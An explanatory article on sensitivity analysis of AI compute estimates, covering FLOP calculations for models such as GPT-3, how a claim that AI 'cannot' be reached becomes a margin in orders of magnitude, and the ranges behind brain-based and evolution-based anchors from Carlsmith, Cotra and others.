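# Sensitivity analysis of estimates of how much compute AI systems need

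## Compute estimates and how a claim of impossibility is built on them

A compute estimate is an estimate of how much calculation is needed to produce or run an AI system. Forecasters compare it with the amount of calculation that money and hardware can provide, and use the comparison to predict when some kind of AI will become feasible or to conclude that it never will. The inputs are uncertain, in some cases by a factor of a thousand. Sensitivity analysis examines which inputs the result depends on and whether the conclusion still holds when they vary within the limits of the evidence.

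### The unit and some familiar sizes

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP is the total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the number per second. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both, so it helps to check whether a figure is a total or a rate.

An AI system uses compute in two phases. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, defines training as the phase in which the system learns patterns from data, and inference as the phase in which the trained system performs tasks. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 174.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token processed. Training takes about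 6, because it also involves working out how to correct each parameter. GPT-3's training compute is therefore 6 × (1.746 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would need 3,640 days for it, almost ten years. This calculation leaves out attention, an operation in the network that usually adds less than 10%.

At 2 FLOP per parameter, GPT-3 uses about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP to process each token. It would have to process 900 billion tokens for its users before inference had used as much compute as training.

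Training compute is harder to count for newer models because developers often add reinforcement learning after the first round of training. In this stage, the model generates answers and the developer's software adjusts the model according to the answers' scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8 FLOP per parameter for each token generated at this stage, or 10 if a second copy of the model serves as a reference. "Training compute" can mean the first round alone or the whole sequence, so an estimate should specify which.

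Differences between these figures are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. According to *Data on AI Models* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The largest training run in Epoch AI's list of key findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly 1,600 times GPT-3's total, or 3.2 OOM more.

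Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given result. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimates that between 2012 and 2018, the physical compute used in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold while methods became 25 times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grew 7.5 million-fold, or 6.9 orders of magnitude, of which 1.4 came from better algorithms.

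The multiplier depends on how it is measured and on the size of the training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective compute is defined only relative to a chosen performance metric and reference model. An earlier estimate put the algorithmic gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but at a scale of 10^16 FLOP the gain could be as little as 20-fold, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). These figures differ by 3 OOM, yet forecasters often enter the multiplier as a single number.

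### Where the estimates came from

Early estimates were of the compute needed to run a mind rather than train one. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take 10^9 instructions per second, and matching the brain, which is about 100,000 times as large, would take 10^14. Ray Kurzweil estimated 10^16 calculations per second in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers in his 2009 post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* and expected 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020. Later work estimated training compute instead. The best-known example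 is Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020), which was followed by Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and by *GATE*. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecasting group AI Futures Project considers the record of the brain-based method surprisingly good, as Kurzweil and Legg have held to dates in the late 2020s since about 2000. Moravec's forecasts are weaker support, since by the same account he predicted 2010 in 1988 and had moved to 2040 by 1999.

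### Turning "X cannot reach Y" into a calculation

Nobody can check the claim that "present methods cannot reach human-level AI" until the person making it specifies the target, the path, the date and the scarce resource.

A small change in the target can greatly change the compute requirement. Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the functions of the brain's regions takes 10^16 calculations per second. To simulate the behaviour of every neuron and connection, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections each, 10^2 transactions per second and 10^3 calculations per transaction, and got 10^19. Someone who starts with "match human performance" and ends with "simulate a brain" has therefore raised the requirement by three orders of magnitude without new evidence. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, from the research group AI Impacts, makes the same distinction. Moravec's and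 Kurzweil's figures implied that affordable hardware already existed or was about four years away, whereas estimates for emulating a brain extended about thirty years further.

The path is the method by which X is supposed to get there. For example, training a network of the present kind on more text probably requires far more compute than running the best program that could ever exist. The path also determines whether the requirement is a total in FLOP, as for training, or a rate in FLOP/s, as for running a finished system at human speed. Subtracting a rate from a total is meaningless because the units differ.

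The date determines how much hardware exists and how good the methods are. The scarce resource may be FLOP itself, but if it is money, chips or electricity, the estimate needs a conversion rate. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) puts the energy used to train GPT-3 at 1,287 megawatt-hours, which works out to about 7 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. Any claim about energy includes a conversion rate like this one, which is specific to the hardware of a particular year.

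With all four settled, the claim becomes a subtraction:

margin = log10(requirement) − log10(supply)

The margin is measured in orders of magnitude (OOM). The claim "X cannot reach Y" means that the margin is greater than zero for every combination of input values that the evidence does not rule out. One such combination with a margin below zero defeats the claim, even if the central values give a wide gap.

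If training some target system required 5 × 10^32 FLOP (an invented figure), the requirement would exceed Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP by a margin of 6 OOM. But a claim that the system cannot be trained in 2030 depends on the compute available then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives growth of about 5x a year in the training compute of the largest models, and calculates that the trend, if it lasted until 2030, would multiply today's compute by roughly 3,000. Supply would then be about 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP, and the margin would shrink to 2.5 OOM. If the requirement is uncertain by 3 OOM either way, its low end is 5 × 10^29 FLOP and the margin there is −0.5 OOM, meaning that supply exceeds the requirement. The central estimate still favours the claim that compute will fall short, but it doesn't justify saying that the system "cannot" be trained.

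A margin below zero proves much less than a margin above zero would, because it removes only compute as an obstacle. Legg concluded from his chart that computer power was unlikely to be the issue any more, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Kurzweil, in Edge's *The Singularity*, likewise called the software the more controversial part.

### Impossible in principle, with present technology, or by a date

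People use "cannot" for claims of very different strength, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

A target is impossible in principle if no supply of compute permitted by physics would be enough. Compute estimates are a poor basis for claiming this about human-level AI. In the *Epilogue* (2005) to his book, Kurzweil put the capacity of the universe at about 10^90 calculations per second, 71 OOM above his own figure for simulating a brain in detail. This ceiling is speculative, but even if it were too high by dozens of OOM, an argument that human-level AI is impossible in principle would have to rest on something other than the quantity of computation. The ceiling also doesn't do much to show that human-level AI is achievable in practice. When a reader of Legg's post brought up a paper on the physical limits of computing, Legg answered that what the laws of physics permit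 and what people can manage to build might be very different.

A claim about present technology holds today's chips, energy efficiency and methods fixed. Stiefel and Coggan's energy argument against superintelligence on current computer architectures is one example. Such a claim can be true when it is made and become false as technology improves. At GPT-3's energy efficiency, the hypothetical run of 5 × 10^32 FLOP would take about 1.6 billion times GPT-3's electricity, some 2 million terawatt-hours. That rules out the run on 2020 hardware, but not necessarily on later hardware.

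Moravec recounts that in the mid-1970s, as the finest details on a chip approached 3 micrometres, experienced engineers published many articles warning that progress was about to end. They cited random scatter in the number of impurity atoms, heat, interference between neighbouring wires, and memory cells that lost their contents to radiation. Manufacturers solved these problems with shorter-wavelength light, lower voltages and better insulators. By Moravec's account, most of the solutions had existed in research laboratories for years while the engineers were perfecting the established process. Similar articles appeared in 1996. Moravec was arguing for a forecast of his own, and two failed warnings do not make the next one false, since a component cannot shrink below the size of an atom. But it is easy to repeat the engineers' mistake of treating the limits of a familiar process as the limits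 of chips in general.

The most modest claim is that nobody will be able to afford the target by a stated date. The supply of compute then depends on what someone would be willing to pay. Moravec thought the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the power needed to mimic a human mind, and that their successors a decade later would have more than enough. He still predicted humanlike machines only for the 2020s, when he expected a "brain" to cost about $1,000, because he saw no reason for anyone to spend tens of millions of dollars on doing what a person can do. Both dates assume the same requirement of 10^14 instructions per second, so the gap of more than ten years between them comes entirely from the budget.

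### Why the direction of a bound matters

For any target and path, there is a minimum amount of compute that would be enough. Nobody knows that amount, but researchers have bounds on it, and each bound supports an argument in only one direction.

If a method is known to work, the compute it uses is an upper bound on the compute needed. GPT-3 was trained with 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, so that much is enough for its performance, but we can't tell from this whether a thousandth of that would also be enough. Such upper bounds tend to fall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by 2 to 6 times a year, which reduces the compute needed for equivalent performance. At that rate, the compute needed to match an old result would fall by 1.5 to 3.9 orders of magnitude over five years.

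Most estimates based on the brain are of how much compute would be enough, not the least that a machine would need. Joseph Carlsmith wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for the funder Open Philanthropy. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. Quoting that figure as a minimum misreads it. Energy arguments about the brain call for the same care. In *Brain limits*, Ralph Merkle calculated that a nerve impulse dissipates 5 × 10^-15 joules each time it jumps a millimetre along a fibre, so a brain running on 10 watts can manage at most 2 × 10^15 such jumps per second. This limits the brain's activity but sets no minimum for a computer, which may have more efficient ways of producing the same behaviour.

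To support "cannot", the claimant needs a lower bound on the compute required that exceeds the compute available. Good lower bounds are rare because they must cover every method on the named path, including those nobody has tried yet. A narrow path makes a bound easier to find. If the claimant fixes the type of network, the training procedure and the measured relation between compute and performance, a minimum follows for as long as that relation holds. However, the conclusion no longer applies to anyone who changes the procedure.

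A claim of impossibility also needs an upper bound on the supply of compute. The largest training run to date gives only a lower bound, because it shows what somebody has already paid for. The most convenient calculation takes the compute the best known method needs and subtracts the largest run so far, so it favours the claim in its estimates of both need and supply. The result is an upper bound on the shortfall. A negative result would clearly show that compute is no obstacle, but a positive one leaves the question open.

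### From a gap to a number of years

When the margin is positive today but supply is growing, the useful question is how long the gap will last. If supply grows by a constant factor g each year, it gains log10(g) OOM a year, and so

years = gap in OOM / log10(yearly growth factor)

A gap of 6 OOM would close in 6 / 0.477, or about 12.6 years, at growth of 3x a year, and in 6 years at 10x a year. Growth at rates close to those of recent years would therefore close a millionfold gap in about a decade, so a gap of that size need not be permanent.

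The growth factor has to be that of the resource the claimant says is scarce. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5x a year, which implies growth of about 1.4x a year for a developer whose budget stays flat. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the calculation is in effective compute, the growth in physical compute is multiplied by algorithmic progress, and the range of 2x to 6x a year for that progress turns 5x into 10x to 30x.

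| What grows | Yearly factor | Years to close 6 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute on a flat budget | 1.4x | about 39 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5x | 15.1 |
| Illustrative slow case | 3x | 12.6 |
| Compute of the largest training runs | 5x | 8.6 |
| Effective compute, slow algorithmic progress | 10x | 6.0 |
| Effective compute, fast algorithmic progress | 30x | 4.1 |

A forecaster can model algorithmic progress as a fall in the compute required or as a rise in the effective compute available. Doing both counts the progress twice, and at 3x a year this adds an error of nearly half an order of magnitude for every year of the forecast.

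The formula also assumes that growth stays constant, which AI Futures Project does not expect, given the limits on chip production, investment and energy. Epoch AI describes one way growth could slow. The leading laboratories still use only part of the world's AI compute, so they have been able to grow faster than total production by increasing their share. Once their share is large, their growth depends more directly on how fast the industry makes chips. If growth runs at 5x a year for four years and at 2.5x afterwards, the first four years close 2.8 OOM of the gap and the remaining 3.2 take another eight years. The total wait is then 12 years instead of 8.6, which is a long delay for anyone planning around the date but does not make the required compute impossible to reach.

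### Points, ranges and distributions

Almost every number so far has been a point estimate, a single best value. A range adds the lowest and highest values the evidence allows, and a distribution adds how probable the values in between are. Legg's post contains all three. For ten years he had given 2025 as his date for roughly human-level AI. When he wrote out his beliefs as a distribution in 2009, 2025 was still the most likely year, but the average was 2028 because the probability he gave to the 2030s pulled it later. His 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. In the comments, Carl Shulman asked why he was so confident when other people with comparable knowledge would give quite different dates. This is a fair objection to any such distribution, which shows how unsure its author is but may leave out how far the author differs from everyone else.

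The ends of the range matter most for a claim of impossibility. A distribution supports a different type of claim, such as that the margin is positive with 95% probability. That may be useful, but it means "unlikely", and a writer who reports it as "cannot" ignores the 5% probability that the margin is zero or negative.

Uncertainty analysis measures how wide the range of results is, given the ranges of the inputs. Sensitivity analysis studies how the uncertainty in a model's output "can be apportioned to different sources of uncertainty in the model input", a definition quoted in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017). Uncertainty analysis ideally comes first, since an analyst has to know how much uncertainty there is before dividing it up. Usage varies across fields. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) notes that economists often say "sensitivity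 analysis" when they mean uncertainty analysis.

The invented claim about 2030 shows the difference. Suppose the requirement is between 5 × 10^29 and 5 × 10^35 FLOP, and training compute grows from Grok 4's level for five years at 4x to 6x a year, which is Epoch AI's 90% interval for the trend. The uncertainty analysis then gives a margin of about −0.9 to 6.0 OOM. Varying one input at a time shows which is responsible for that range. With growth held at 5x, varying the requirement moves the margin by 6 OOM. With the requirement held at its central value, varying growth moves the margin by only 0.9 OOM, and it never reaches zero. A better estimate of the requirement might therefore help to settle this claim, but a better measurement of the growth rate would hardly help.

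Changing one input at a time around a central case is a local method, so it shows how sensitive the estimate is only around that case. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) concentrates on global methods, which cover the whole space of possible inputs. The choice between local and global methods makes little difference when two inputs add up on a logarithmic scale, but it matters a great deal when inputs interact.

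Neither analysis is more reliable than its input ranges. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* describes a temptation that practitioners in several disciplines have noticed. When the output is too wide to be useful, the analyst narrows the inputs until the result is tight and convenient. This is easy to do with compute estimates and hard for a reader to detect, because trimming an order of magnitude from the range for the brain looks like a technical judgement. Analysts can guard against this by setting each range from evidence about that input before they calculate the margin.

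## Setting ranges for the brain's computation

The brain's computation is among the inputs that most need a range set from evidence. Cotra's biological anchors forecast took its figure from Carlsmith, who tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts, and warns that the ones he reached may lean towards low figures. He had little scientific evidence to work from. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of conditions.

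### Four methods and what each one gives

Carlsmith puts the most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method. It adds up the computation needed to model the signals that brain cells send each other, and ignores anything inside a cell that doesn't change those signals. This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He considers this range plausible, and finds stronger reasons to think that less would be enough than that more is needed.

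The functional method starts with the compute a machine uses to do the work of one part of the brain, and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec used the retina, and estimated that detecting edges and motion takes 10^9 calculations per second. But the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to different lighting, and neural networks that predict the output of its cells use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling from the retina to the whole brain multiplies these figures by 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one scales by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The result is 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second using Moravec's figure, or 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s using the neural networks.

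Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts images into categories, needs 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. To scale this up to the whole brain, he guessed how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computation the program would need to match a person. He calls these guesses "very made-up". In his middle case, the program would need 100 times as much computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and the comparable work occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. That work therefore takes up 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, which implies 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His low and high cases widen the range to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

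The brain's energy use gives something closer to an upper limit. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A machine running on the brain's 20 watts can therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each FLOP erased a single bit, that would also be the limit in FLOP/s. The limit falls to about 10^21 FLOP/s with 8-bit operations, and to about 10^19 with the multiplier circuits in use when Carlsmith wrote. However, it applies to conventional computing, and the brain may not compute conventionally. In theory, a system can carry out long computations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith still thinks it unlikely that matching the brain would require more compute than the limit allows, partly because several of the experts were confident that it wouldn't.

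The last method infers the brain's computation from how fast it moves information. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain communicates no better than a V100, a graphics chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either calculation.

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain | Kind of figure |
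|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | 10^13 to 10^17 | Best guess at an amount that is enough |
| Retina, from Moravec's figure | 10^12 to 10^15 | Rough guess that covers only part of what the retina does |
| Retina, from neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 | Weak evidence for higher figures |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Rough guess |
| Energy limit | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 | Upper bound, but not airtight |
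| Communication | 10^14 or less; 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Unchecked estimates |

The table contains no lower bound. Christiano expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks, in which case its computation would help estimate the minimum compute needed as well as how much is enough. Carlsmith did not investigate this, so anyone who wants to use a brain figure as a minimum would have to investigate how efficient the brain is.

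Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at less than 10%. For a sensitivity analysis, this means a central value of about 10^15 with a long tail above it. The mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 is not a probability interval, so an analyst who uses its ends as hard limits cuts off the tail. The lower limit is also a problem for claims of impossibility, because they have to hold at the lowest requirement the evidence allows, and the evidence does not establish 10^13 as that minimum.

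### Rebuilding the range from its factors

Neurons communicate mainly by electrical impulses called spikes, which they pass on through connections called synapses. If a signal is one spike arriving at one synapse, the core of the mechanistic estimate is a product of three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

| Factor | Low | High | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
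| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 1 OOM |
| Signals per synapse per second (average firing rate) | 0.1 | 1 | 1 OOM |
| FLOP per signal | 1 | 100 | 2 OOM |
| Product | 10^13 | 10^17 | 4 OOM |

The middle values on a logarithmic scale are roughly 3 × 10^14, 0.3 and 10, and their product is 10^15, the same as Carlsmith's central figure.

FLOP per signal contributes half of the width and has the least measurement behind it. The low value comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. The high value starts from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOP to model how a spike's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith rounded this up to 100 to allow for anything else that might matter.

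Carlsmith allows another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether the neuron fires, which the product does not cover. The low figure covers one very simple operation every 10 milliseconds. The high figure covers the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, which takes about 120 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond. For 10^11 neurons, the total is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per signal for learning, which changes the strength of synapses. He adds nothing for other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, because most are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes.

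Carlsmith's ranges for synapses, firing decisions and learning all have an upper end of 10^17 because of the way he built the budget, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. He says that he did not analyse them independently. He began with one FLOP per signal and then noted how much a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover.

The assumption that a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives could change the result more than any of the three factors. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. At 1,000 steps a second and one FLOP per step, this would require 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s before any allowance for complexity. The top of Carlsmith's range would then be the bottom of the new one. Carlsmith thinks the idle steps need no computation as long as the synapse isn't changing, but this is a judgement about how to model the brain, and better counts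 of synapses or spikes wouldn't test it.

### How good the counts are

The number of neurons is the best-known figure in this field, but it hardly affects the result. The usual estimate of 86 billion comes from Azevedo and colleagues, who counted 86.1 ± 8.1 billion in 2009. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* records that they used four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) argues that nobody can properly justify the current estimates, and that the available studies allow a range of 61 to 99 billion.

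Neuron counts for the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, differ more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies whose averages were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. The lowest individual count was 7.2 billion and the highest was 32 billion.

These disagreements are large for an anatomist, but they add little uncertainty to a compute estimate. Goriely's whole range spans 0.2 orders of magnitude, and the highest and lowest figures for the cortex differ by only 0.6 orders of magnitude. Carlsmith rounds the number of neurons to 100 billion, and the resulting error is negligible next to the four orders of magnitude of uncertainty from the other factors.

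Synapses are harder to count. They are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them, and they start to decay shortly after death. Carlsmith's range of 10^14 to 10^15 follows from the usual figure of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. AI Impacts gives a much narrower range of 1.8 × 10^14 to 3.2 × 10^14, which spans a quarter of an order of magnitude.

Revised figures for firing rates have changed the estimates most. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and some early estimates used an average of about 100. Recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 times a second. Even these may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

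Carlsmith relies mainly on the brain's energy supply to estimate how often neurons fire. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or 0.94 if every assumption favours spikes that use little energy. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. This is better evidence than the recordings because it does not depend on which cells the electrode finds. Lower rates also reduce older estimates, such as Kurzweil's 10^19 for simulating every neuron and connection, which assumed 100 transactions per second at each connection. With 0.1 to 1 and everything else unchanged, his formula gives 10^16 to 10^17. But several of the experts used rates of up to 10 a second, and if they are right, the top of Carlsmith's range rises to 10^18.

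### What networks that imitate one neuron imply

The most striking evidence for a higher figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron. Given the same inputs, the network needed seven layers to predict well, to the millisecond, when the model neuron would fire.

Carlsmith estimates that the network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, this comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, more than four orders of magnitude above the top of his range. Dividing by 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second gives 2 million to 200 million FLOP per signal, whereas he allows 1 to 100. If the brain's computation did require this much, the uncertainty about synapses and firing rates would matter little by comparison.

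There are good reasons not to treat this figure as the compute the cell actually requires. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the target cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the compute goes to reproducing one feature of the cell. They also describe the size of their network as an upper bound and expect a smaller one could do the same job. And the network reproduces individual spikes and voltages very precisely, but the brain may not need that precision.

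A more basic problem is that imitating something can take far more computation than the thing itself does. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which can't perform every task that a supercomputer predicting it can. To avoid this problem, the researchers proposed testing whether a real neuron can be taught a task that normally takes a large network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could learn it.

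Anatomy also gives a reason to think that a neuron's branches, its dendrites, cannot add much compute. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear operation to the sum, at 10 FLOP. The total is 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs first go to ten branches, each with its own nonlinear operation, the total rises only to 1,120. A dendritic tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, so the increase is at most about elevenfold. But this limit applies only if the model without branches also processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate counts only spikes that arrive, and if each branch needed updating every millisecond, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could raise the estimate by a similar factor. He concludes that dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about the compute needed for firing decisions.

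So the imitation network can't serve as a lower bound, but it is a reason to keep the upper tail. Its figure is just above 10^21, a level to which Carlsmith gave a less than 10% chance.

### From running a brain to training one

To get a training requirement from a figure in FLOP/s, a forecaster needs a length of time. The simplest choice is a human life up to adulthood, about 10^9 seconds or 32 years:

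10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

The choice of age makes little difference, since stopping at 18 would lower the result by a quarter of an order of magnitude. The estimate of the brain's FLOP/s matters much more, since a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and 10^21 FLOP/s would give 10^30 FLOP.

GPT-3 used about a third of 10^24 FLOP, and Grok 4 used 500 times that amount. The largest training runs have used more compute than a brain does in a lifetime, even at the top of the mechanistic range. Training may require more than a lifetime's computation, though, because evolution shaped the brain before birth, and a developer who starts with a random network may have to reproduce some of that work. Cotra treated the lifetime figure as the low end of what training might take, and the computation of evolution as the high end.

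### The evolution figure and the dispute over it

The evolution figure is the total computation of every nervous system that has ever existed. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out how Cotra arrived at it. Neurons appeared about a billion years ago, which she enters as 10^16 seconds. At any moment there were about 10^21 animals, and the average one computed about as much as a roundworm, 10^4 FLOP/s:

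10^16 s × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so rounding it to 10^16 alone lowers the estimate by half an order of magnitude. The calculation is based on the idea that human engineers can search for intelligence at least as efficiently as natural selection did, so evolution's total computation is a soft upper bound on what they will need. Cotra gave this estimate a weight of 10% in her forecast.

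Jennifer Lin and Nuño Sempere object that the calculation includes animals' brains but not their environment. Animals evolved by acting on their environment, so rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating it too. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much compute Sempere's examples would add. Running the recommended hardware for the video game Minecraft for 10^16 seconds takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere for that long takes 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both are more than 11 OOM below 10^41 FLOP, so on these figures, including the environment would barely change the estimate.

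However, this assumes that 10^21 animals can share a world that runs on one gaming computer. In Cotra's calculation each brain uses 10^4 FLOP/s, so the environment needs more compute than the brains once it takes more than 10^4 FLOP/s per animal. That is a low threshold compared with the 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s that the Minecraft hardware provides for a single player. Nobody proposes giving every animal that much, but doing so would require 5 × 10^48 FLOP for the environment, and the compute for the brains would be negligible in comparison.

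A blogger known as meanderingmoose went further and estimated the compute needed to simulate the living world from a count of atoms. At one FLOP per atom per second, which is probably far too low, the simulation would take 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world that could still produce intelligent life, and made little progress.

Ege Erdil got around the problem by treating the whole Earth as a computer with an energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules a year. By Landauer's principle, that would pay for 10^47 bit erasures a year at 3 degrees above absolute zero. He then made four reductions:

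- 2 OOM because the Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero
- 2 to 3 because a FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures
- 4 to 5 because real systems are far less efficient than the limit
- 2 to 3 because most of the energy did nothing for evolution

This left about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt kept the energy budget but replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human being. They reason that an average joule of sunlight must have produced less computation than a joule in a person. Their upper bound is 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's energy consumption and about 1.7 × 10^40 using the whole body's food intake. Their best guesses are much lower, at 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37. They suggest that readers who accept the approach lower Cotra's upper bound from 10^41 to about 2 × 10^40.

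The published description of the method is not enough to reproduce these numbers. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that efficiency, Erdil's energy budget over a billion years would give 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about 6.5 OOM above the published bound. Ahuja and Schmidt's spreadsheet must therefore contain further reductions, for example for energy that never reached a living thing, and the upper bound depends on those reductions as much as on the estimate for the brain. The proposed change from 10^41 to 2 × 10^40 is 0.7 OOM, which is small compared with the five OOM between their own lower and upper bounds for the whole-body version. They acknowledge that the approach also does not answer Lin and Sempere's objection that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself did.

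Evolution's total may even be too low to serve as an upper bound. Intelligent observers only exist where evolution produced them, so the Earth may have been unusually lucky, and a second attempt might take much longer. Erdil estimates that correcting for this adds up to 6 orders of magnitude, but nothing if the important abilities all arose in the last 10 million years. Even without the count of atoms, the figures in this dispute span ten orders of magnitude, from about 10^37 to 10^47 FLOP, compared with four for the brain.

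### Estimates that share a brain figure

Carlsmith found nine estimates from 1989 to 2017 that multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate and some unit of computation per signal. Their results lie between about 10^12 and 10^17. The estimates differ mainly in the counts they use, so this range is not a consensus among independent methods, and if the shared method is wrong, all nine are wrong.

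AI Impacts' estimate from communication is only partly independent of Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate, even though it comes from a comparison with supercomputers. AI Impacts measured the brain's communication by multiplying a synapse count by a firing rate, which gave 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 spikes arriving at synapses a second. It then multiplied that by 500 to 600 FLOP per signal, the ratio it had found in supercomputers. Carlsmith's product uses the same kinds of synapse count and firing rate, so only the FLOP per signal has a different origin.

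The evolution estimates also depend on a figure for the brain's FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt use one to convert energy into computation, and they point out that Carlsmith's figure affects all of Cotra's anchors. Their upper bound of 6 × 10^40 is not far from Cotra's 10^41, as they note, but the two methods are less independent than they look. Only the version that uses Landauer's principle needs no brain figure, so only it could have confirmed the agreement. It gives much higher results, 10^45 in Erdil's calculation and an upper bound of 6 × 10^46 in Ahuja and Schmidt's.

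Cotra's lifetime and evolution figures are linked in this way too, since both scale with the computation assumed per signal. A roundworm has about 7,000 connections between its neurons, so 10^4 FLOP/s amounts to roughly one FLOP per connection per second. If a signal takes 100 times as much computation as forecasters assume, both figures rise by two orders of magnitude and the gap between them stays at 17 orders of magnitude.

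A second estimate confirms the first only to the extent that their inputs differ. If two estimates are each uncertain by one order of magnitude and their errors are independent, their average is uncertain by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. If the whole error comes from a brain figure that they share, the average is as uncertain as either estimate alone. An analyst who draws the inputs at random many times should therefore draw the brain figure once per round and use that value in every estimate that depends on it.

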